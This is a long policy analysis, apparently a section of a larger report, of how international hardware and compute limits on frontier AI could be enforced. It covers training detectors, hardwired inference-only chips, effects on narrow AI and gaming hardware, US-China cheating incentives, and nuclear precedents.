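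In April 2026, Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested such detectors against operators who disguise their work. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari reported five rounds in which they invented disguises and then improved the detector. It averaged 95 per cent on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases. It also mistook about 3 per cent of non-training work for training. A regulator can catch more violations by accepting more false alarms, but with millions of chips even a low error rate would create a lot of work for inspectors.

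More importantly, the method assumes that the operator can't falsify the sensor readings. A cloud company can ensure this when it monitors its customers, but a government that owns the chips can tamper with them. Preventing that requires secure hardware, but Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034.

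Alexander reports a more optimistic estimate of one to two years for the monitoring equipment in Plan A. But *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist and core work is not started or not on track. The essay adds that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and each other's inspectors, so supporters are wrong to call the arrangement "trustless".

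Inspectors can reliably check that a data centre is switched off. Governments could therefore enforce a ban even without a trustworthy way to tell training from inference, but they would lose the existing AI services that the limits are supposed to spare.

### Training on scattered machines

Someone who could not hide a large cluster might spread the work over many small ones. This is difficult because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each, one full exchange is a terabyte, which takes more than two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Researchers have found ways to exchange less data less often, and leading AI companies still publish this research.

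In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander writes that the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used proper AI chips in different places. He also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could recruit in secret.

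This is good evidence that nobody can yet train a frontier model on scattered machines, but it is less reassuring about whether MIRI's cap could be enforced. If we take Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP as frontier scale, 0.1 per cent of that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's cap and fifty times the level at which its monitoring begins.

MIRI's draft already counts such machines as one cluster, but the violation would be hard to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He admits that a competent adversary might evade the traffic monitoring, and that tracking smaller clusters would be more intrusive.

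### How long detection stays good enough

A cap that is high enough to enforce may eventually be too high to prevent dangerous models, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train them. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP when a treaty begins. The table shows how long it would be before 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest cluster that satellites can detect, could train one in 100 days, and how long before 100 H100-equivalents could.

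| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10,000 are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.8 | 11 |
| 3-fold | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The starting figure is an illustration, since nobody knows the true requirement. A tenfold higher figure would add about two years at the threefold rate. Newer chips shorten the times because they fit more computing power into the same building. But progress in methods would probably slow under a hardware limit, for the reasons described in the growth models.

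The AI Futures Project accepts that detection will eventually fail. Alexander writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, no agreement between distrustful countries can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A therefore aims to finish safety research within a decade or two. MIRI wants a halt that could last much longer, so it also has to slow improvements in methods.

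Enforcement could also fail suddenly, because a finished model needs so few chips to run. Its parameters are easy to copy, and Barnett says that proving to a rival that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. If someone trained a model that was dangerous or could do AI research by itself, inspectors would have to find every cluster able to run it. Barnett considers the creation of such a model, like the spread of better algorithms, almost impossible to reverse. He argues for tracking chips now, before anyone has decided on a halt, because governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

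### Restraining research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a research ban like MIRI's. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a possible model for rewarding informants, pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Known AI companies could have resident inspectors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978, and software could screen their code for forbidden work.

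Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on large, monitored clusters and look for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory might still invent a new method on a few chips, but it couldn't scale the method up in the world's big data centres.

Enforcement is more plausible here than it would be for a ban on programming, because fewer people are involved. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research. He guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative.

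If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a threefold yearly gain would fall to about 12 per cent a year with a tenth of the effort, and to about 1 per cent with a hundredth. The 2.2 years in the table above would become at least 22. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, so a tenth as many would usually make more than a tenth of the progress. Those who remained might also belong to a well-funded state programme. But even a much smaller slowdown would help a treaty last.

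The main weakness of enforcing hardware limits is that many discoveries need little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Scale-dependent inventions, like those Gundlach and colleagues studied, would be harder to test in secret.

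Automation is a more serious threat. A secret project run by people needs rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the model. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a mixed precedent for enforcing hardware limits. It lets members demand short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so nobody knows how it would work against a major state hiding a violation.

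### The surveillance objection

Critics of Plan A object to what governments could do with the equipment even if it worked. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would let governments tap nearly all large-scale inference and read it as plain text. If people come to rely on AI for almost everything, as the plan predicts, a government could read how a company designs its products or how an opposition candidate plans a campaign. The essay compares this to giving the state access to every file on everyone's computer, and asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

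Plan A promises consumers privacy through "zero data retention", meaning AI companies would not store their conversations. But according to the essay, the full guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI alone was using to serve customers at the end of 2025. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. The two governments could also drop the privacy rules without weakening their leverage over each other, so the treaty itself gives them no reason to keep the promise.

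Restrictions on research would intrude in other ways. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression and to suppress legitimate science.

Alexander replies that Plan A would regulate chips much as the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers of these medicines register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies must prove they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and nobody thinks the rules have created a police state. Chip factories are fewer and easier to inspect. He guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th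 to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden, and that chip prices would rise by a few per cent.

He adds that much of the feared surveillance already exists. Banks identify who sends and receives ordinary payments, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user's violent conversations to the police, months before that user killed eight people in Canada. He also says that in January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules requiring chipmakers to check their customers and their customers' customers, and that these rules drew no comparable outcry.

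The comparison works well for factories, sales and buildings. It doesn't address the objection about inference, because a pharmacy database records who bought a drug but not what the patient told the doctor. Existing surveillance also doesn't justify a system that could cover far more of life. Some readers also replied that expensive server chips become affordable home hardware within a few years, so a rule written for data centres could later apply to hobbyists.

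A Plan A co-author responded to the essay by asking whether surveillance would be any better without the plan, when a few companies or governments might control the most powerful AI with no public oversight. The co-author also said the plan would still work with much more private inference, which suggests that its least popular feature isn't essential. A commenter replied that the governments carrying out any such plan would have a reason to prefer a version that gave them more power.

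An early halt could avoid some of this. Under the regime Barnett describes, governments would not need to read what existing models write, because those models are not yet dangerous enough to require it. They would have to monitor inference only if someone had already trained a dangerous model. But the regime requires a ban on research, which Plan A is meant to avoid by making research public.

### Whether the United States and China would cheat

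A country that secretly continued while its rival stopped could gain a lasting military and economic lead. The two sides would also have different interests in an agreement. Alexander thinks China would welcome one because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees it this way. China leads in areas including batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and might not believe that trailing by eight months in AI threatens its future. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and would give up the larger advantage. The Plan A author replied that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal.

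To deter cheating once a deal is in place, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's computing power, but a country that did so would lose its own too. According to the essay, this would be a much weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but experts might disagree about whether the evidence shows a secret AI project. A country might also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to cheating. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, destroying both sides' chips could benefit China.

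Enforcement would also have to be fast. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a delay of days in destroying a cheater's chips could be fatal, because the cheater might have disabled the shutdown mechanisms in advance and sent troops to defend its data centres. One suggested remedy is to forbid each country any military presence near its own data centres. The arrangement gets harder once a third power has frontier AI.

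Barnett is more hopeful. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and he thinks leaders frightened enough to halt their own AI programmes would also be willing to punish a country that cheated. But such agreements can end, as the last START treaty did in 2026 after the United States and Russia had fallen out over Ukraine.

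*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the temptation to cheat changes during a pause. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. Most of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. It has less to learn as it catches up, so if the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to close the gap. The leader would have those 12 months to detect the violation and respond.

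But in the model both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. After two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers this happens after 18.9 months. Joint safety research delays that point to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing at all.

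Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Gan's payoffs and costs are assumptions, so the months are illustrations, not forecasts. Slower growth in compute would give both countries more time. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it supports limiting chip production rather than limiting training alone. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a secret project could not speed up by adding new hardware, and only better methods would keep shortening the time available to respond.

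## What hardware limits would cost narrow AI and ordinary computing

A limit on the supply of chips affects everyone who uses them, including hospitals and weather services that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Supporters of a halt say these users have little to fear. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that we could stop companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow and still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as we do today. That claim applies only to existing models. Whether people could also keep building new narrow systems depends on how much compute those systems take to train.

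### Narrow systems on the FLOP scale

Most narrow systems with known training compute fall below MIRI's cap, but the largest biology models do not.

| System | What it works on | Training compute (FLOP) | A new model of that size under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader (illustration) | X-ray images | 3 × 10^20 | No permission needed |
| ESM2-150M | Protein sequences | 10^21 | No permission needed |
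| AMPLIFY-120M | Protein sequences | 1.6 × 10^21 | No permission needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 4 × 10^21 | No permission needed |
| ProtBERT | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^21 | No permission needed |
| GraphCast | Weather forecasts | 10^22 | On the monitoring line |
| AlphaFold 3 | Proteins bound to other molecules | 7 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein design | 1.07 × 10^24 | Ban, unless exempt |
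| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Ban, unless exempt |

The figures for ESM2-150M, AMPLIFY-120M and ProtBERT come from *ProtModernBERT* (2026), which estimates training compute with the rule used for language models, six operations per parameter per token. The figures for AlphaFold and GraphCast are rough estimates based on the hardware Google DeepMind used, assuming it ran at half its peak speed. AlphaFold 2, for example, trained for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, each capable of about 6 × 10^13 operations per second.

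Makers of mammography software rarely publish their training compute, so the first row is only an illustration. Suppose a network performs a trillion operations on each image, and its developers show it a million images 100 times each. Training takes about three times as many operations as running the network, so the total is 3 × 10^20 operations. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could do that in under three months.

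*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but that figure belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion. The paper gives a training set of 771 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, one pass through that text would take the small model only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, while the large model would reach the higher figure after about 2.4 passes. The large version is therefore 7 per cent over MIRI's cap, and the small one, which anyone can download for research, is far below it.

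Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, exceeds the cap more clearly. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took more than twice the compute the cap allows. Everything in the table used less than a quarter of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill.

It is harder to tell how hardware limits would affect driverless cars and recommendation systems. Tesla said at the start of 2025 that it had a cluster of about 50,000 H100s for training its driving software. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and 10^25 in a little over two days. A company can therefore use a cluster of nearly frontier size for one narrow task, though this doesn't show that any single driving model has used that much compute.

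Recommendation systems raise a different problem because companies have to keep training them as people's tastes and the goods on sale change. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes jobs that train a model on GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) and then publish a snapshot of it for use. A company with 100 H100s in constant use would reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 12 days if inspectors added up all the updates to one model, but might never reach it if they counted each update separately.

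### Old systems, new systems and prices

The proposals would take away very few existing systems. The post-training limit that Scher and colleagues set for current models is about 27 times the compute used to train AlphaFold 2. The maker of the imaginary mammogram reader could retrain it from scratch more than 300 times before reaching that limit. Under such a treaty, most narrow AI systems could therefore keep running, and their developers could keep them up to date.

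Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train a successor to Evo 2 at the same scale without an exemption, though better methods might recover some of the loss. In the protein models above, ESM2-150M used a sixth of ProtBERT's compute, and *ProtModernBERT* attributes reductions of this kind to better training data and recipes. A team that was 7 per cent over the cap, like ESM3's, could train for slightly less time.

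Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's approved list of methods may matter more than the limit on size. Developers of narrow AI regularly borrow techniques from general AI. For example, ProtModernBERT adapts a language model's design to proteins, and ESM3 splits proteins into tokens much as a chatbot's model splits text. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to be limited enough to let people build beneficial narrow models. But if the ban worked, it would also stop most of the research that has led to better architectures for those models.

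A simpler rule could block narrow research by accident. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that one way to enforce a temporary pause is to require companies to spend all their compute on inference for customers. Read literally, this rule would stop Google DeepMind, which also makes frontier models, from training the next AlphaFold or GraphCast. The rule is presented as a stopgap, and a short interruption would do limited harm, but a lasting version would need an exception for narrow training.

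Prices could rise or fall. A pause would free chips that companies had been using for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. Their proposal would cut the research share to 19 per cent and raise the customer share to 51 per cent. The company could then serve 2.7 times as much demand with the same hardware, which should make access cheaper. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap on this research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

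Over a longer period, a limit on new chips would instead raise prices, since demand would keep growing and worn-out chips would need replacing. Supervision would also add to the cost of small training projects. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, one of 10^22 costs about $10,000. An inspector's visit and a few weeks of waiting could easily cost a university laboratory more than the computation. MIRI could avoid much of this by raising the monitoring threshold for recognised narrow uses, but that would require a way to recognise them.

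Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't quantify either. The largest loss is probably the better general models that nobody would build, and its size depends on how useful, and how dangerous, those models would have been.

### Judging an exemption

Exemptions, such as the one for self-driving cars in MIRI's draft, are meant to handle cases that a compute threshold misclassifies. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

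An inspector could learn more from what goes into a model and what comes out of it than from the developer's stated purpose, because a company could call almost any model medical. Evo 2 reads and writes DNA, so nobody can ask it to design a better training algorithm. A model like it would be a good candidate for an exemption even at 10^25 FLOP. A general language model that is further trained on a million radiology reports can still do most of what it could do before, so that training should count as post-training of a general model, however narrow the product's market.

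Driving lies between these cases. A network that turns camera images into steering commands is narrow by this test, but developers increasingly want driving models that can also reason about unusual scenes and understand spoken instructions. Inspectors would have to test what such a model can do on tasks other than driving, and repeat the test whenever the developer changed it.

A narrow model can also be dangerous in its own field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that European law should treat ESM3 as one of the riskiest models. It focuses on the small open version because a malicious user could copy and run that one most easily. A training cap would hardly affect a model that small. A government worried about engineered viruses therefore needs separate rules for biology models, and those rules should still apply to developers who are exempt from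 a limit on AGI.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which tries to avoid most of these judgments. Governments would change which chips factories make instead of asking what each training run is for.

*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by the Berkeley economist Eichengreen, statistician Fithian and philosopher Holliday, proposes starting a pause by halting production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. Until enough of these existed, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody was training on them. They would then phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart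 the race. The three think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If training methods became 1.9 times as efficient each year, about 160 of the same chips could repeat the run in the same time after ten years. If they became three times as efficient each year, two chips would be enough. Progress in methods would probably slow during a pause, but hardware limits would still depend on phasing out nearly all the old chips well before the ten years were over.

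Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training requires. It would stop an AI system from training its successor, just as it would stop a person from training a model. Engineers could build such a chip in several ways, some of which rule out training more firmly than others.

The mildest limit would be to give the chip plenty of memory and little arithmetic capacity. This balance suits text generation. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that a GPU uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity while it writes an answer. But a model has to read the prompt before it can answer, and reading a long prompt keeps the arithmetic units fully busy, as training does. A chip with weak arithmetic would therefore be slow to read the long documents and codebases that companies now give their agents.

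Manufacturers have started dividing these two jobs between chips for commercial reasons. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes systems from Nvidia, and from AMD with its partner Cerebras, in which one chip reads the prompt and another writes the answer. This only partly helps the plan, because the chips that read the prompt are ordinary GPUs, which can also train models.

Engineers could also slow the connections between chips. This would hurt training badly because the GPUs have to share their results at every step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. But large models also need fast connections at inference, because one chip can't hold them.

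The strictest hardware limit is to build the model into the chip. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, already markets such a chip, the HC1, which AI Central's *Hardwired* describes. Its transistors encode the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so it never has to fetch them from memory. It produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws around 200 watts. It cannot run any other model or train one.

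Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by 2026 standards, and its 8 billion parameters fill a hardwired chip of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that standard equipment can print. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 would need 125 chips. A model with 10 trillion parameters, Nesov's guess for the largest models of 2026, would need 1,250. Nobody has yet shown a set of hardwired chips that large working.

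### What chip designers say about frozen models

No chip company has published a detailed answer to the hardwired pause, but engineers have been arguing about hardwired chips for other reasons. Their main complaint is that such a chip becomes obsolete as soon as someone releases a better model. Mint, the Berkeley paper, accepts this but replies that a pause would remove the problem, because a factory could keep making chips for existing models for years if no new frontier models appeared. This reply is convincing for frontier models.

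Fixing a whole model into a chip works less well for small models that do specific jobs. *Exstill* (2026) observes that these models change every few months even though their jobs stay the same, so it proposes a chip that fixes only the architecture (the pattern of calculations) and lets the owner load new parameters. This would suit narrow AI much better, because a hospital could install an improved model without buying new hardware. But the chip would also run an unapproved model with the same architecture. Preventing that would require a lock that accepts only parameters with a regulator's digital signature.

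Hardwired models are also hard to correct. *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, an article in the Finnish trade magazine ETN, objects that nobody can repair, fine-tune or replace such a model without making a new chip. That is slightly too strong, because the HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model's behaviour. An adapter could correct an unwanted behaviour or add some knowledge of a field, but it may not fix a serious security flaw discovered after a million chips have shipped.

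Adapters also show why "inference-only" is a matter of degree. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes software that trains adapters for models of up to 4 billion parameters with the help of a phone's AI chip, which manufacturers include mainly to run finished models. Training pauses when the battery reaches 40 °C. Nobody will train a frontier model that way, and the Berkeley plan only requires training to be impractical. Still, a determined programmer can usually do some training on a chip that multiplies large grids of numbers and accepts new parameters, so regulators would have to test each design against people trying to misuse it.

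A hardwired pause would harm narrow AI most by gradually removing chips that can train models from ordinary data centres. Training a weather model or a mammogram reader requires such a chip, however small the run. Under MIRI's draft, most of this work would need no permission. To keep some of it possible under a hardwired pause, Mint proposes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Scientists already share telescopes and particle accelerators this way, so the idea is workable for a few large projects. It would poorly serve the thousands of companies and hospitals that now train a small model whenever they need one.

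The authors argue that the pause would not crash the American economy, because companies could keep selling inference. Existing models would remain useful, and businesses have not yet made full use of them. But training-capable chips would lose value as governments phased them out, and factories would need time to change over. The Mint article adds that the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. A customer whose chips could run only one company's model would have to replace them to switch to a competitor.

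### Narrow tools built on general models

The strongest objection to all these plans is that narrow AI is no longer a separate industry from general AI. AlphaFold 2 had its own design and training data and did one job. Many medical, legal and translation tools are now general models with instructions, a database and perhaps some further training. Driving is moving this way too. In 2024 Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini. Training EMMA to drive took only a small fraction of the compute used to train Gemini.

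The compute used to train such a tool is a poor guide to how a limit would affect it. A developer could still make a legal assistant from a 2026 model and improve its database, instructions and fine-tuning for years. But the assistant would no longer get a better base model every few months, as it does now without any effort by the developer. This loss would be small at first and grow every year, and a count of the systems that remain legal would not measure it.

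People who want a halt can reply that this is a loss of progress in general AI, which they openly intend to stop, and that it shouldn't also be counted as damage to narrow AI. That is logically right, but politically it means they can't tell a hospital that its tools will keep improving at the present rate. They can say that its existing tools will keep working and that dedicated systems like AlphaFold can still get better.

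A halt might even revive systems built for a single task. Companies have used general models for narrow jobs partly because the next general model would soon outperform anything specialised. Without that prospect, a firm would have more reason to spend two years building a network that only reads scans. It is unclear how much of the lost benefit such systems would recover. They would probably do best where specialised data are plentiful, as with proteins and weather, and worst in law or customer service, where a tool needs broad knowledge of language and the world.

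The overlap also makes the limit harder to enforce. If every industry runs on the same few general models, each industry has a reason to ask for an exemption to improve them, and any one exemption would permit the training the limit is meant to prevent.

### Gaming cards, phones and supercomputers

Gaming cards are the consumer product closest to an AI chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and others, so their draft counts computing capacity, regardless of how a chip is labeled. One gaming PC is far below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Exceeding the limit would take about 190 RTX 4090s in one place at the speed Byrnes quotes for the card, or around 50 at its faster low-precision rating. Players at home would notice nothing, but a large gaming café or an animation studio might have to register.

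A stricter plan could tax powerful gaming cards or require manufacturers to redesign them to be poor at training models while still handling graphics well. A tax would discourage bulk purchases, but every gamer who bought a card would pay it too. Nvidia tried a similar restriction in 2021, when it limited how fast its RTX 3060 could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to keep the cards for gamers. Within weeks, it accidentally released software that lifted the limit. A restriction built into the chip would be harder to remove, but it would also make the cards worse for gaming, because modern games use AI arithmetic to sharpen their images. Plan A's defenders expect only modest costs for chip buyers, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers".

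Gaming cards would matter more under a hardwired pause. If they stayed on sale, about ten of them could in theory train a model like AlphaFold 2 in 100 days, and small narrow AI projects would survive outside the scientific preserves. If governments treated the cards as training-capable and stopped production, gamers would lose their supply of new cards because of a risk that comes from data centres.

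Hardware limits would affect phones and laptops less, because AI chips depend on parts of the supply chain that consumer chips mostly don't use. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic chips. A government could therefore limit AI chips by restricting packaging and memory, without affecting most other chip production. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, by supporters of MIRI, likewise argues that factories could keep making phone chips while inspectors checked that they made nothing else. Lower demand for AI memory might also make ordinary memory cheaper, since the same companies produce both.

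Hardwired chips would change this balance. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, but it takes a lot of silicon per model. If the world replaced its GPUs with sets of 125 or more hardwired chips, AI would compete with phones and laptops for capacity at logic-chip factories, where it now uses a small share. Older factories could meet some of this demand, because the HC1 uses a manufacturing process several years behind the most advanced.

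Scientific computing has less protection than consumer electronics, because supercomputers often use the same GPUs as AI companies to simulate the climate, materials or nuclear fusion. MIRI's draft counts every supercomputer as a cluster that requires monitoring. Simulations would remain legal, but laboratories would have to accept inspectors and prove that their machines were not training models. Under a hardwired pause, laboratories could not buy replacements from ordinary production, since a chip that only runs approved language models can't run these simulations. They would need either a different chip, fast at high-precision arithmetic and poor at AI, or a place in a scientific preserve.

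### A freeze on all data centres

Sanders's data-centre moratorium treats all AI uses alike, so it avoids having to classify chips, models and purposes. It would not affect gaming cards or a hospital's own servers, but everyone who relies on large data centres would have to share the existing ones.

Under a hardware limit, computing capacity would go to whoever paid most. Demand for tokens is growing so fast that a fixed supply would soon become expensive, and a frontier laboratory can outbid a weather service. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* reports that engineers have already reorganised their computing jobs to free each set of GPUs about half an hour sooner. Savings like that would help operators of narrow AI for a while.

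Larsen and Dean's proposal restricts research inside frontier companies and gives the compute to their customers. The moratorium instead limits total compute and lets the companies decide how much of it to keep for research. A company that expected the moratorium to last might well prioritize research, since better methods would be one of the few ways left to get more out of its chips.

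## Historical cases, and the argument that hardware limits are unnecessary

The drawbacks of hardware limits would be hard to justify if attempts to hold back a technology always failed, or if people could manage the dangers of AI some other way. There is no worldwide hardware limit to study, so evidence on whether restraint can work has to come from other technologies.

### Technologies people gave up

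Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Countries have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of the risks and the cost. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

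So people don't always build a powerful technology just because they can. These cases are weaker evidence that a government can decide to stop one, because the people in charge often gave up because they thought the project wouldn't work or would cost too much. It is hard to tell from the records which reason was decisive. But historians tend to pay little attention to projects that nobody built, so there are probably more cases of restraint than they have noticed.

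Restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before there was anything to sell, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI doesn't meet the first two conditions, because companies earn money from every model and several compete in two rival countries. Public opinion is more promising for supporters of a limit, since Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

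One precedent for hardware limits is the history of neural networks, which may have arrived decades late because the computers and funding of the time favoured programs that manipulated symbols by fixed rules. A shortage of suitable machines can evidently hold back a line of research without any ban. But it also steers researchers towards methods that suit the machines they have, and under a hardware limit those could include the brain-like methods that worry Byrnes.

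### Nuclear power and nuclear materials

American nuclear power plants were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s. Then safety regulation tightened and construction costs rose steeply. No reactor that American companies started building after 1978 entered commercial operation until 2023. The rest of the economy kept growing, and the government enforced the rules without a police state. This is a good counterexample to the claim that only a world government could hold back a major technology.

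American nuclear regulation is a poor guide to how well a hardware limit would work. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead, whereas nothing else does the job of a frontier model. A limit meant to prevent superintelligence would also have to hold everywhere, and American rules didn't stop other countries from building reactors. France opened most of its reactors after 1978, and China is building dozens.

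Control of nuclear materials is a closer match. Like advanced chips, highly enriched uranium and plutonium are physical goods that only a few facilities can make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors account for material in those units. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though far more could build them.

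But chips have many more uses than highly enriched uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons need around 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring its enrichment. An inspector who finds 10,000 H100s can't tell from the chips whether their owner trains frontier models or runs a video recommendation system. The inference-only chips in the Berkeley plan would be the closest equivalent to reactor fuel.

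The quantity needed for a bomb is also fairly stable. By the standard estimate, the compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would shrink to about 100 grams in five years. Civilian exemptions have weakened even nuclear controls. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

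Most successful restraints on a technology have lasted no more than about 50 years. These cases show that a halt of a few decades is possible, but they differ too much from AI, and from one another, to give a probability of success. The same differences weaken historical arguments against limits. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them, but this doesn't show that a country could hide data centres that use as much power as a town.

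### What happens when a restriction ends

Critics of a pause worry about overhang, unused capacity that builds up during a restriction and permits a sudden jump afterwards. The argument goes as follows:

1. Governments ban larger training runs, but manufacturers keep making more and better chips.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments.
3. The ban expires, a new government repeals it, or the treaty behind it collapses.
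4. Companies immediately train far larger models than before, using all the methods and chips that have accumulated.
5. Several years' worth of progress arrives within months. Safety researchers get little time with the intermediate models, and everyone else gets little time to adapt.

If this is right, a pause could be worse than steady growth. In slides on the World Bank's website, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that nonproliferation in general worsens catastrophic risks by making shocks much more sudden when they do occur.

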